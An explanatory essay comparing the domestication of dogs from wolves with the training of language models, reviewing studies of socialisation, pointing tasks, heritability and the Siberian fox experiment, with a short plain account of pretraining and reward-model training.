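# What the comparison of dogs and wolves shows about AI systems trained to fit human norms

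## What is domestication, and why compare it with training an AI system?

The domestic dog descends from the grey wolf. *The Indispensable Dog* (Wynne, 2021) reports that it was the first animal people domesticated, at least four thousand years before sheep and goats, and that there are now around 800 million dogs. Most of them live on what people throw away. Wolves in Scandinavia that scavenge human refuse run off when a person comes within about 200 metres, whereas free-ranging dogs around villages in rural Ethiopia let people come within about 5 metres. Some writers on artificial intelligence see a parallel between domestication and the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The companies that build these models also start with something that does not reliably behave as people want and turn it into something that mostly does.

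Upbringing alone does not fully explain the difference between dogs and wolves. A wolf pup that people take from its mother in the first days of life, bottle-feed and keep among them can grow up tame, but it still behaves differently from a dog. In *Comparing the tractability of young hand-raised wolves (Canis lupus) and dogs*, Ujfalussy, Virányi and colleagues (2020) repeatedly tested 16 wolves raised this way and 11 dogs with a similar upbringing between the ages of 3 and 24 weeks. In one test, an experimenter let each pup chase a paper ball and then tried to get it back. At nine weeks, the dogs returned the ball more often than the wolves did. Four of the 16 wolves growled, snapped or showed other aggression when the experimenter reached for it, and none of the dogs did.

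In other tests, the wolves sat for a piece of food about as readily as the dogs at most ages, and they came when called just as fast until they were about four months old. The wolves and dogs differed most when the animal had something it wanted to keep, so the difference between them is narrower than the words "wild" and "tame" suggest.

### Taming, socialisation and domestication

Taming happens to an individual animal. Serpell (2021), in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?*, distinguishes it from habituation, in which an animal stops fleeing people because they have so far done it no harm. A tame animal seeks people out because it has formed social bonds with them. An animal is usually tamed through socialisation, which means raising it among people so that it accepts them. Wolf pups form their first attachments between roughly one and three weeks of age. Fear of strangers then sets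 in, and by five or six weeks new bonds are hard to establish. Modern socialisation projects therefore take wolf pups from their mother before three weeks, when they are nearly blind and not yet weaned.

Taming an animal does not change its offspring. The pups of two tame wolves are ordinary wolf pups, and someone has to bottle-feed and tame them in turn. Elephants are the standard example. *The Australian dingo*, a paper on whether dingoes are untamed or feral, repeats Jared Diamond's observation that Hannibal's war elephants were tamed wild individuals, as Asian work elephants still are.

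Domestication, by contrast, is heritable change, over many generations, in a population that breeds under human influence or control. Biologists have not agreed on a definition. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, reviewed about fifty published definitions and identified nine conditions, including benefit to humans, deliberate breeding and ownership. They keep only the requirements that the change be heritable and that it happen to a population. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects to a recent proposal that drops heritability and looks only at how far a population now depends on human surroundings. By that test, bed bugs are domesticated and racehorses are not. The objection seems right, because a definition that ignores inheritance leaves out what separates a dog from a hand-raised wolf.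 The word "influence" in the definition above means that it also covers animals that changed without anyone setting out to breed them.

Much of the research on dogs concerns their social cognition, the abilities an animal uses to perceive, predict and respond to others. In the best-known experiments, researchers test whether a dog will follow a pointing finger to hidden food.

### Why researchers raise wolves and dogs alike

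A pet dog and a wild wolf have different ancestors and have led different lives, so either could explain a difference in their behaviour. Researchers can separate the two causes only by giving both animals the same upbringing. If the difference then disappears, upbringing produced it, and if it remains, inheritance is the likelier cause. Dogs raised by their own mothers provide a further comparison. Ujfalussy and colleagues included 12 such puppies in the fetching test and some of the calling tests, and found no difference between them and the hand-raised dogs. Ordinary dogs therefore did not need intensive human care to perform as they did in these tests, and the wolves that received it still did not match the dogs.

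"The same upbringing" can mean different things. *Wolves Are Better Imitators of Conspecifics than Dogs* describes how staff at the Wolf Science Center in Austria separate both wolf and dog pups from their mothers within ten days of birth and raise them in groups of their own kind, with people present throughout the first five months. In Budapest, each wolf had its own human foster parent and lived in that person's home for its first two to four months.

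Such details can determine the result. According to *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity*, an earlier team tested the Budapest wolves at 16 weeks with a procedure from child psychology in which a caregiver and a stranger take turns leaving and returning. The dog pups treated their owner differently from the stranger and the wolves did not, so the team concluded that wolves cannot become attached to people. But Lenkei, Újváry and colleagues (2020), in *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler*, found that adult wolves showed more stress when their handler left than when an unfamiliar person did. Another group reported that its wolves could tell a familiar person from a stranger. Critics replied that several people had raised those wolves in litters, so the familiar person was not a dedicated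 caretaker. The group answered in *Commentary by Gácsi et al. (2023) highlights general misconceptions* that she had spent more time with the pups than anyone else and that the wolves evidently knew her. A claim that wolves "cannot" do something with people should therefore specify the animals' age and how people raised them.

Even careful rearing leaves two further problems. First, pups treated identically do not have identical experiences. A pup that finds people interesting will learn more about them than a less interested pup in the same room. Ujfalussy and colleagues point out that such differences accumulate, which is a reason to test animals young. But testing them young raises the second problem, because wolves and dogs may mature at different speeds. When the experimenters brushed the pups at 12 weeks, the wolves tried to bite more often than the dogs. Four weeks later the dogs were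 biting more too, and the difference had shrunk.

The other problem is that nobody can test the wolves that dogs came from. *Japanese wolves are most closely related to dogs* explains that most researchers think this population is extinct, because no living wolf population is known to be closer to dogs than the rest. Living wolves have also changed. *Ancient DNA suggests modern wolves trace their origin* to an expansion out of Beringia, the land that once joined Siberia and Alaska, at the end of the last glacial maximum (the coldest part of the last ice age). Herders then killed wolves for thousands of years, presumably the bold ones first. Part of the difference between dogs and living wolves may therefore exist because wolves became shyer. Ujfalussy and colleagues accept that, for this reason, their own results may overstate the effect of domestication.

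### When and how it began

Estimates of when dogs split from wolves have ranged from 135,000 to 15,000 years ago, according to *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026). Serpell gives a narrower range of 40,000 to 15,000. The firm evidence comes from the recent end of these ranges. Marsh and colleagues used nuclear DNA to identify a dog about 15,800 years old at Pınarbaşı in Türkiye and another about 14,300 years old at Gough's Cave in England. The two were genetically very similar although they lived at opposite ends of the known geographic range, so dogs as a population must be somewhat older than either. Several much older skulls and jaws that archaeologists had identified as dogs, including one about 34,000 years old from Goyet in Belgium, turned out to belong to extinct wolves.

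No one knows where this happened or among which people. *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe* (Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which at least two distinct wolf populations, neither yet identified, contributed to dogs. The paper also describes a small, 13,700-year-old canid from Goyet whose bones carried red stains and marks of human handling. It cautions that the animal may have been tame even though its ancestry was entirely wolf, because taming, as defined above, leaves no trace in the genome.

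There are two main accounts of how the domestication of wolves started. In one, people took pups from dens, reared them and kept the ones that turned out well. In the other, wolves came to feed on scraps around human camps, the bolder ones ate better and left more offspring, and the population grew tamer without people intending it.

Serpell favours the adopted pups and calls the scavenging account untenable. He argues that people would have left too little food for wolves to live on. A wolf needs up to about 3 kilograms of protein-rich food a day to breed successfully, and hunter-gatherers of the period lived at perhaps 2 to 12 people per 100 square kilometres, with fewer than 30,000 in the whole of Europe. Recent hunting peoples also tend to dispose of carcasses carefully to keep them from scavengers. In addition, a wolf that has lost its fear of people without forming a bond with them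 is dangerous. In Algonquin Park in Canada, four wolves that had grown used to campers' handouts attacked people five times between 1987 and 2000.

The adoption account also has weaknesses. It relies on the behavior of recent hunter-gatherers, direct evidence of pet keeping in the ice age is scarce, and grown wolves are difficult to live with. Adopting wild pups also doesn't always lead to domestication. Aboriginal Australians habitually took dingo pups from the wild and kept them as cherished pets, but the animals usually wandered off as adults and bred in the bush, so people had to tame each generation anew. Serpell suggests that the difference for wolves was that ice age people had a surplus of meat, which Aboriginal Australians lacked. People can meet only about a fifth of their energy needs from protein, so in winter ice age people may have had lean meat to spare for animals that stayed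 to breed.

Another old objection to the scavenging account is that natural selection would have been too slow. Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues (2025) tested this with a computer simulation in *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection*. Each simulated animal's tolerance of humans is scored from 0 to 1. A higher score makes an animal better at getting human leftovers but worse at getting wild food, and an animal that gets neither starves. The survivors breed, and their pups mostly inherit scores close to their parents'. The simulation runs for 15,000 years, and the researchers count a split into two populations only if the scores form separate clusters for 1,500 years in a row.

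With the default settings, the population split in 74.2% of runs when females preferred males with a tolerance similar to their own. Without that preference, it never split. When the researchers kept the preference but varied the other settings widely, the figure fell to 6.7%. They conclude that the scavenging account can't be rejected on lack of time alone, and say that their results neither prove nor disprove it.

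That is a fair reading, but the simulation otherwise gives the account little support. Its default settings have human leftovers making up 15% of all available food on average, which looks high given Serpell's population figures, and the amount of human food was one of the settings that most affected the results. No one has shown that ancient wolves chose mates by their tolerance of people. Present evidence favours the account in which people adopted wolf pups, though not by enough to settle the question, and both accounts could be partly true. They share one point that matters for the comparison with AI: behaviour around people affected which animals left descendants, and nobody at the start was trying to make a dog.

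### How developers make a language model

Developers of language models, by contrast, know roughly what they are trying to make. A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment.

The first stage is pretraining. The weights start out random, and the developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each point in the text, the model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the model can continue almost any kind of text, whether a recipe, a legal brief or a stream of abuse. It is not yet useful to talk to. If asked a question, it may produce five more questions,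 because lists of questions are common on the web.

Everything after that is post-training, which usually begins with examples. People or other models write conversations in which the assistant replies as the developer would like, and the model learns to predict these in the same way as the earlier text. It then tends to answer questions, to do so in a certain tone, and to decline certain requests.

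Good examples are expensive to write, and judging which of two replies is better is easier than writing a better one. Developers therefore show raters pairs of replies to the same request and record which they prefer. They use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to give high scores to replies the raters would probably have approved of. The language model then generates replies to many requests, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version, because otherwise the model can end up producing replies that score well but that no person would like. Many developers also replace some of the human ratings with written principles, and use automatic checks for work such as mathematics and programming, where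 a computer can test the answer.

In its simplest form, the analogy is that people kept the wolves whose behaviour suited them and after many generations had dogs, just as developers keep the adjustments that make a model's replies suit the raters and after many rounds have an assistant. The LessWrong post *machine pastoralism* likens adjusting weights to animal husbandry rather than to building a beast out of gears. A writer for the website Human Progress considers domestication a better guide to how AI will evolve than competition between firms in which the market eliminates weaker systems. Breeding acts on a population, whereas training adjusts one set of weights, and how much that difference matters depends partly on the mathematics of each.

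The analogy is useful mainly because it raises three questions. The first is which trait was selected. People who kept the more agreeable wolves may have been favouring skill at reading humans, friendliness, or a readiness to give way. Similarly, a rater who prefers one reply to another may be rewarding its accuracy or only its manner. The second question is which other traits came along unintentionally with the selected one. The third is whether the animal or the model understands the norms it fits. A norm is a shared standard of how one should act, and others may criticise or punish those who break it. A dog that leaves the roast on the table may have some grasp that the roast is not for dogs, or it may have learned what happens if it takes food while someone is in the kitchen.

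## Do dogs read human signals because of breeding or because of upbringing?

Skill at reading humans may be the trait that people favoured in the ancestors of dogs. The domestication hypothesis is that selection during domestication produced dogs' skill with human signals. Its strong form predicts that dogs will do better than wolves however people raise the two, and that a dog's own experience of people will make little difference. The main rival explanation is that dogs learn to follow human gestures because they grow up with people who feed them, in which case wolves with a suitable upbringing should learn to do the same. Most of the evidence comes from one simple test, and much of the disagreement is about how researchers carried it out.

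### The object-choice task

In an object-choice task, a person points or looks at one of two containers and the animal chooses one. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi, Gyoöri and colleagues, 2009) describes a typical version. The experimenter stands just behind the midpoint between two plastic bowls about 1.5 metres apart. A handler holds the animal on a leash 2.5 metres away. In four warm-up trials, the experimenter drops food into one of the bowls while the animal watches, so that it learns the bowls can contain food.

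After that, she turns away to hide the food, puts both bowls on the floor and holds her hands at her chest until the animal looks at her. If necessary, she calls its name or claps. She points at the baited bowl for one second and brings her hand back to her chest. Then the handler lets the animal go. The animal gets the food only if it goes to the baited bowl.

An animal that ignores the gesture will be right about half the time, so the chance level is 50%. The experimenter hides the food equally often on each side, so an animal that always goes left also scores 50%. An animal that is only guessing can still score well in a short test. Over 20 trials, it will get 14 or more right about once in 17 tests, and 15 or more about once in 50. Researchers usually want the probability of a lucky result to be below one in 20, so a single animal needs at least 15 correct choices. They also average scores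 across a group, and that average can be reliably above 50% even when few of the individual scores are.

Dogs and wolves might find the food by smell instead of reading the signal. Experimenters therefore rub both bowls with food first and add control trials in which nobody gives a signal. An animal relying on smell would still do well in these trials. Gácsi and colleagues ran them with six adult wolves, which scored no better than chance, and other teams have found the same result with both species.

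The type of pointing matters a great deal. If the hand touches the bowl or stays next to it while the animal chooses, an animal that has learned to associate hands with food can choose correctly just by walking towards the hand. Researchers call a point "momentary" if the person withdraws the hand before the animal sets off, and "distal" if the finger stays about 50 centimetres or more from the bowl. To follow a distal momentary point, the animal has to watch the person, take a direction from the arm and remember it. Wolves have had the most trouble with this type.

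### The case for breeding

Brian Hare and colleagues published the best-known evidence for the domestication hypothesis in 2002. They first compared 11 dogs with 11 chimpanzees. The experimenter reached towards the container that held food, looked at it and marked it with a wooden block. Nine of the dogs used this signal to find the food more often than expected by chance, but only two of the chimpanzees did. Chimpanzees are far more closely related to humans than dogs are, so the skill doesn't simply reflect kinship with us.

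Next, the team tested seven adult dogs and seven adult wolves, all raised by people. The experimenter gave one of three signals: looking at the container and tapping it, looking and pointing at it from 10 to 15 centimetres away, or pointing at it while looking at the animal. Every dog beat chance with at least one signal. No individual wolf beat chance with any of them, although the wolves as a group did when the experimenter looked and pointed at the container. In a separate memory test, five dogs and five wolves saw where the food went and had to wait before choosing. The two species did equally well, so the wolves were not simply worse at every task in which a person hides food.

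The last experiment used 32 dog puppies between 9 and 26 weeks old. Some lived with families, while the others had stayed with their littermates in a kennel, where they saw people for a few minutes a day. The kennel puppies followed gestures as well as the family puppies did, and older puppies did no better than younger ones. Wolves with plenty of human contact thus seemed to lack a skill that dogs with little human contact had, as the domestication hypothesis predicts.

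A year later, *A Simple Reason for a Big Difference* (Miklósi, Kubinyi and colleagues, 2003) suggested that the wolves' problem might be simpler than an inability to understand gestures. The Budapest team gave pointing tests to four wolves that had spent their first months in human homes. All four chose correctly when the experimenter touched the bowl, and two could follow a finger held 5 to 10 centimetres from it. At first, none followed a brief point from farther away, but the team tested them every week for seven months, and one wolf eventually chose correctly 80% of the time. At least some wolves could learn to follow this kind of pointing with enough practice.

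The team also tested what wolves and dogs do when a task becomes impossible. Over six trials, each animal practised getting meat by either opening a bin or pulling a rope, and wolves and dogs were equally fast. The experimenter then secretly fastened the lid or the rope and gave the animal two minutes. In the bin test, five of seven dogs looked at a person during that time, compared with two of seven wolves. In the rope test, seven of nine dogs looked at a person, typically after trying for about a minute, compared with two of seven wolves.

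Miklósi and colleagues concluded that dogs have a genetic predisposition to look at people, and that this could also explain the pointing results. A wolf that doesn't look at the experimenter's upper body can't see which way she pointed. On this account, breeding gave dogs a habit of looking at people rather than an understanding of gestures, and this habit gave them many more chances to learn what gestures mean.

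Wolves may also fail to look back because they keep working at the lid, which leaves less time to turn round. Miklósi and colleagues argue that both species were equally motivated, since they were equally quick when the task was possible. But an animal's speed at a task it can do is weak evidence of how long it will persist at one it can't. *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves* (Lampe, Bräuer and colleagues, 2017) reports that other researchers have found wolves more persistent than dogs when exploring new objects. In one test with a puzzle box, the dogs failed even with a person encouraging them, and the wolves did equally well whether or not anyone was present. The 2003 experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from an interest in people and how much from persistence.

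There is better evidence that looking back, when it happens, is a form of communication. Riemer, Bonorand and Stolzlechner (2024), in *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing*, tested 83 dog puppies only six to seven weeks old. Each puppy first got food by knocking over a cup, and then found the cup fixed to the surface. Of the 68 puppies they could analyse, 31 looked from the cup to a person's face, or the reverse, within two seconds. Puppies that did this more often also whimpered more. When the researchers showed the puppies a moving toy instead, 50 of 72 looked between it and a person in the same way.

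The puppies could have looked at the person simply because a person is the most noticeable thing in an almost empty room. Riemer and colleagues tried to rule this out by counting only looks at the face, for which a small puppy usually has to lift its head. Their result suggests that puppies may look to people for help or information very early. It doesn't show that they do so whatever their upbringing, because these puppies lived mostly inside breeders' houses and an experimenter had visited them 12 times. In an earlier study, only 7 of 97 two-month-old puppies looked back and forth during an impossible task. That test was shorter, but about 29% of the puppies that Riemer and colleagues tested had done so within the first minute.

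### Wolves that follow a point

In 2008, three psychologists at the University of Florida, Monique Udell, Nicole Dorey and Clive Wynne, reported that wolves at Wolf Park in Indiana followed human pointing at least as well as pet dogs. They had gone there because the park's managers thought their wolves paid close attention to people. *Wolves show scientists are barking up the wrong tree* (University of Florida, 2008) describes the test, in which an assistant stood between two empty paint cans and pointed at one, with the finger at least half a metre from it. The team gave the same test to pet dogs and to strays in a county animal shelter.

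The wolves and the pet dogs followed the point more often than chance, and the shelter dogs did not. The wolves and pet dogs had similar average scores, but more wolves than pet dogs succeeded individually. If the strong form of the domestication hypothesis were right, the shelter dogs should have done as well as the pet dogs, because they are equally domesticated, and the wolves should have done worse than either.

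*Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs' understanding of human referential communication* notes that other teams have also found that dogs with less exposure to people, such as shelter dogs, do relatively poorly. This may be because they have had fewer chances to learn, or because a shelter is a stressful place to be tested. The Florida team also found that pet dogs did well indoors but badly outdoors, possibly because there was more to distract them outside. Dogs in both settings had the same kind of upbringing, so a low score doesn't always mean that an animal lacks the skill.

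Hare's team had also tested the two species in different settings in 2002. Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010) point out in *What did domestication do to dogs?* that the dogs were indoors with nothing between them and the experimenter, while the wolves were outdoors and behind a fence. When the Florida team tested pet dogs outdoors, those with a fence in the way scored lower than those without one, and the gap was about as large as the one between wolves and dogs in 2002. This is a serious problem for the 2002 comparison, but not for the finding that kennel puppies did well, because they faced no such disadvantage.

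Udell and colleagues also question whether giving dogs and wolves the same upbringing makes for a fair comparison. They estimate that dog pups form bonds readily for about 16 weeks and wolf pups for only about three, so each further week of human company affects a dog more than a wolf. A caregiver might have to fit 16 weeks of socialisation into three to give a wolf equivalent experience. In addition, the Budapest wolves moved out of human homes after three or four months, while the dogs stayed with their families. The people who had raised the wolves then visited them once or twice a week, although the owners of the farm where the wolves lived saw them every day.

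Udell and colleagues propose the Two Stage Hypothesis in place of the domestication hypothesis. They argue that an animal of any species must first come to accept people as companions early in life. It can then learn to follow the movements of human hands and arms because doing so leads to food. The theory still leaves a role for breeding, because domestication lengthened the early period in which dogs can come to accept people, but it doesn't require dogs to have inherited any special understanding of them.

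Gácsi and colleagues objected in turn to the Florida experiment. The assistant's arm was still pointing when the wolves chose, which made the task easier than a true momentary point. The Florida team had also used clicker training, in which a click signals that the animal has earned a reward, and this probably improved the scores. So Gácsi and colleagues ran their own comparison, with hand-raised wolves and with dogs at three ages.

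At eight weeks, the main difficulty was getting wolves to take part. Only 6 of 13 wolf pups completed the first session. Most of the others would not stay at the starting point or did not choose the bowl they had just seen food drop into. Three more completed a second attempt a week later. The experimenters used an easier gesture at this age, a brief point with the finger about 30 centimetres from the bowl. The nine wolves chose correctly 66% of the time and seven dog puppies 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the comparison leaves out the four wolves that were hardest to manage, so it may overstate how well wolves in general would do.

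When a person pointed briefly at a container from a distance, seven four-month-old dogs followed the gesture more often than chance, but seven wolves of the same age did not. The wolves had lived in close contact with people from their first ten days, whereas the dogs were ordinary pets, so the more intensive upbringing did not close the gap at that age. Eight adult wolves, with an average age of four and a half and no special training for the task, did as well as eight pet dogs.

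The wolves at all three ages took longer than the dogs to make eye contact with the experimenter, and they struggled more against the handler. Adult wolves that made eye contact sooner also chose correctly more often. The correlation was strong, at −0.86, but it came from seven animals. The younger wolves showed no such link. Attention to the experimenter may explain part of the difference in scores, but something else probably also lowered the wolves' scores at four months.

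With only eight animals in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference between adult dogs and wolves, and the difference at four months only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The adult wolves had also appeared in public shows and films, which gave them an unusual amount of practice with human signals. That is a reason not to assume that every tame wolf will follow pointing, though it doesn't count against the claim that wolves can learn to.

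Lampe and colleagues compared adult wolves and dogs with more similar histories. They tested 12 wolves and 14 dogs that lived in packs under the same conditions at the Wolf Science Center in Austria, along with 12 pet dogs. If living in a human family has an effect, the pack dogs and the pets should perform differently. Each animal stood behind a fence and chose between two objects on a table by touching a target.

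The researchers used three kinds of clue. In the communicative condition, the experimenter got the animal's attention and then looked or pointed at the right container. In the behavioural condition, she reached for the container or tried to open it without addressing the animal. In the causal condition, she hid under the table, and the animal might hear food rattle in one container and nothing from the other, or see one object lying flat and another tilted as if something were underneath.

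All three groups followed the communicative clues, with no detectable difference between them. None of them could use the behavioural clues. Only the wolves did better than chance with the causal clues, even though they watched the table for less time than the pack dogs did. Lampe and colleagues conclude that dogs and wolves can both learn to use human signals if they grow up with people, and that domestication made dogs worse at solving physical problems on their own. They add that wolves may know more about objects because they spend more of their lives exploring them.

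The second conclusion is less secure than the first. Wolves scored somewhat higher than pack dogs overall, but a statistical test found no clear evidence that the size of their lead depended on the kind of clue. Each animal had only 28 trials across all the conditions. The wolves' success with looking and pointing is harder to dismiss, because it agrees with results from adult wolves in Indiana and Hungary. It also fits the canine cooperation hypothesis, which holds that dogs' cooperation with people builds on social abilities already present in wolves (Range and Virányi, 2015, *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation*).

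### Puppies and pedigrees

Adult wolves may have caught up with dogs only after years of practice. If dogs inherit an advantage, it should be easiest to see in puppies, which have had little time to learn. Udell and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which puppies already followed several kinds of human signal at six weeks and did no better at later ages, up to 24 weeks. The researchers concluded that exposure to people has no major effect on the skill. In 2021, Hannah Salomons and colleagues reported that dog puppies read human gestures better than wolf puppies, although the wolves had had more human contact, so greater exposure to people can't explain the dogs' advantage. The difference could still reflect the wolves' shorter period for forming bonds.

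Emily Bray and colleagues, also in 2021, asked whether the differences among dog puppies run in families. They tested 375 eight-week-old puppies from an organisation that breeds service dogs. ZME Science's *Puppies are likely born with the ability to communicate with humans* lists 98 Labradors, 23 golden retrievers and 254 crosses between the two. The puppies followed human gestures from the first trial and did not improve during the test, which suggests they weren't learning the task as they went. The University of Arizona, where Bray worked, explains that the researchers knew each puppy's pedigree, so they could compare how closely related the puppies were with how similarly they behaved. Genetic differences accounted for more than 40% of the variation in how well the puppies followed pointing, and for a similar share of the variation in how long they looked at a person talking to them.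 For three other measures, the share was below 20%.

Figures like these are estimates of heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is due to genetic differences. As a formula:

heritability = variation due to genetic differences ÷ total variation

If siblings score more alike than cousins, and cousins more alike than unrelated puppies, genes may be the reason, provided that relatives don't just share similar surroundings. A heritability of 40% means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in scores within a population, not that 40% of any one puppy's skill comes from its genes. The figure therefore depends on which population is studied. If breeders raise all their puppies in much the same way, upbringing will cause little of the variation, and the genetic share will be larger. The same genes would give a lower figure in a mixture of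 pampered pets and neglected strays.

Heritability among dogs can't by itself explain why dogs differ from wolves. Suppose a breeder splits many litters at random, sending half of the puppies to live with families and keeping the rest in a bare kennel. Later, the family puppies follow pointing 70% of the time and the kennel puppies 55%. Within each group, some pedigrees may do better than others, and heritability may be 40% in both. The 15-point gap between the groups would still be due entirely to upbringing, because the random split gave them the same mix of genes.

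Watching human faces could have zero heritability among dogs even if the whole difference between dogs and wolves in this behaviour were genetic. This would happen if selection had long ago given every dog the same genes for it, because dogs would then no longer differ in those genes. Evidence about the difference between dogs and wolves has to come from comparing them after a similar upbringing, or from crossing them and checking whether the behaviour is inherited along with particular genes.

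The heritability estimate does show that a breeder could probably improve the average puppy's score by choosing parents that score well. If ancient wolves varied in the same way, selection could have improved their ability to read human signals. Miklósi and colleagues saw some variation even among their few hand-raised wolves, and suggested that this variation may have made the species easier to domesticate.

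Which trait the puppies inherited is also uncertain. Cimarelli and Range (2022), in *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, note that in the pointing test the finger stayed close to the baited cup until the puppy chose. A puppy could succeed by going to the hand, without understanding that the person was communicating. Every puppy also took this test just after a very similar one, in which the experimenter put a yellow block next to the baited cup. Scores in that earlier test had low heritability. If both tests measured the same sensitivity to human communication, their heritability should have been more similar. Cimarelli and Range suggest that the puppies were tiring by the pointing test, so their scores partly reflected how long they could pay attention.

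Cimarelli and Range have a similar objection to the other highly heritable measure, how much a puppy looked at a person who was talking to it. Each puppy was alone in a pen, so it may have looked at the person merely because nothing else was happening. A talking person and a moving toy in the same pen would have made a better test. The puppies had also had contact with people before testing. The University of Arizona describes this one-on-one contact as limited, but Cimarelli and Range learned from Bray that people had handled the puppies every day, and breeders had been asked to begin special stimulation exercises when the puppies were five days old. These points don't invalidate the heritability estimate, but the trait it measures may be better described as "attentiveness" or "boldness" than as "social skill".

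*Data from ManyDogs 1* describes the first joint study by ManyDogs, an international group of researchers who run the same experiment at many sites. The group wanted to know whether dogs respond to pointing as a form of communication. The dogs followed it less reliably than earlier work had suggested. Large joint projects are less likely than a single small experiment to produce an impressive result by chance, so the weaker figure deserves more trust. If ordinary pet dogs are only moderately good at following pointing, their advantage over wolves is smaller, and breeding has less to explain.

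Dogs seem to care whether a signal is meant for them. *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs' understanding of human referential communication* cites several studies in which dogs followed a gesture more often after the person had made eye contact or spoken to them. In some cases, these cues led dogs to make worse choices. An animal can therefore be very responsive to people without being good at working out where the food is.

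### What dogs inherit

Very few of these experiments gave dogs and wolves the same upbringing and the same test. *In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) reports that comparisons between species have rarely matched either, though some recent work on dogs and wolves is an exception. It also notes that most experiments use pets and working dogs, not the village dogs that make up most of the world's dogs. A typical experiment therefore compares a few unusually sociable wolves with dogs from an unusually privileged minority. The paper also compares dogs with other carnivores, other social hunters and other domestic animals, and concludes that dogs' mental abilities are not exceptional.

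This evidence contradicts the strong form of the domestication hypothesis. Wolves can learn to follow human gestures, including difficult ones, and a dog's experience of people appears to affect how well it follows them. Upbringing alone is not a convincing explanation either. At four months, hand-raised wolves were still guessing at a gesture that ordinary pet dogs could follow. Adult wolves that chose as well as dogs after years among people were still slower to look the experimenter in the face.

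Gácsi and colleagues explain this combination with a synergistic hypothesis. Selection made dogs better at resisting impulses, such as lunging for the food, and more inclined to attend to people. A puppy that waits and watches learns more about human signals, which gives it more reason to keep watching, so a small inherited difference can grow into a large difference in behaviour. Selection need not have acted on gesture reading itself, since fox kits from a line bred only for tameness followed human signals as well as dog puppies did.

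This is closer to the Two Stage Hypothesis than the dispute between the two groups might suggest. Both theories combine an inherited readiness to engage with people and a good deal of learning, but they differ over what that readiness consists of. Udell and colleagues think it could be just a longer period in early life when a pup accepts people easily, whereas Gácsi and colleagues think dogs are also more attentive and have better self-control. Raising wolves even more intensively is unlikely to settle this, because the Budapest pups already had human company around the clock from their fourth day of life. On present evidence, dogs differ from wolves mainly in how early and how readily they pay attention to people, and much less in what they can learn from them.

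## Was it skill, friendliness or deference that was selected in dogs?

Wolves would have been easier to live with if they understood people, did not bite, liked company or gave way to them, and wolves with any of these traits would probably have ended up watching people closely. Researchers therefore can't tell from the attentiveness of modern dogs which trait was selected, and have to look for situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour.

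### Four explanations

The skill account extends the strong form of the domestication hypothesis from reading gestures to working with people. It predicts that dogs will do better than wolves at tasks that need a human partner.

On the tameness account, selection acted only against fear and aggression. As Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes it, the ancestors of dogs already had social skills, but fear or lack of interest kept them from using those skills with people, and breeding removed the obstacle. Biologists call this a correlated response, meaning that selection on one trait changes a linked trait that nobody selected. If the account is right, breeding animals only for tameness should also make them better at following human gestures. According to Range and Virányi, its supporters later extended it to say that dogs also became more tolerant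 of one another.

The sociability account, or hypersociability hypothesis, is that dogs became unusually keen on company. *The Effect of Domestication and Experience on the Social Interaction of Dogs* (Lazzaroni, Range and colleagues, 2020) explains that this keenness need not be specific to people. A dog would show it towards any companion it had bonded with. If the hypothesis is right, dogs should seek contact with people more than equally socialised wolves do, whether or not they get food for it.

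The last explanation starts from the canine cooperation hypothesis. Wolves hunt, defend territory and raise pups together, so they have to watch one another and tolerate one another around food. Range and Virányi argue that dogs only had to lose their fear of people more easily to work with them, because wolves were already attentive and tolerant enough. A well-socialised wolf should therefore cooperate with a person as successfully as a dog does. Range, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2019), in *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans*, later added that selection made dogs more deferential, meaning readier to let the other party lead and to avoid conflict with it. On this view, dogs and wolves should succeed equally often with people but in different ways.

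More than one of these could be true, since selection may have favoured different traits at different times.

### The Siberian foxes

The tameness account has the advantage of an experiment in which people did the selecting. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark variant of the red fox, at an institute in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Lyudmila Trut joined him at the start and was still leading the work almost six decades later. Belyaev suspected that people began domesticating every species by choosing the calmest animals, whatever they later wanted the animals for.

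Trut describes the yearly test in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Wearing gloves two inches thick, she walked up to each fox's cage, stood beside it, opened the door and put a stick inside. The calmest foxes got the highest scores. Most of the early foxes attacked or cowered at the back, but a few just watched, and the team bred from those. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) reports that the tameness score was the only criterion for breeding and that about the top 10% of each generation became parents. In other accounts the share is higher, but still below 20%. The team also avoided mating close relatives, to keep inbreeding from confusing the results.

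The first few generations of selected foxes tolerated people but didn't seem to enjoy their company. In the fourth and fifth generations, pups that could barely walk wagged their tails when Trut approached. In the sixth, some pups whined for attention and licked people's hands. These foxes, which the team called "elites", made up 2% of the sixth generation, about 35% of the twentieth, and about 70% by 2017, after 58 generations. By the fifteenth generation, the foxes' stress hormone levels were about half those of wild foxes, and their bodies had also begun to change.

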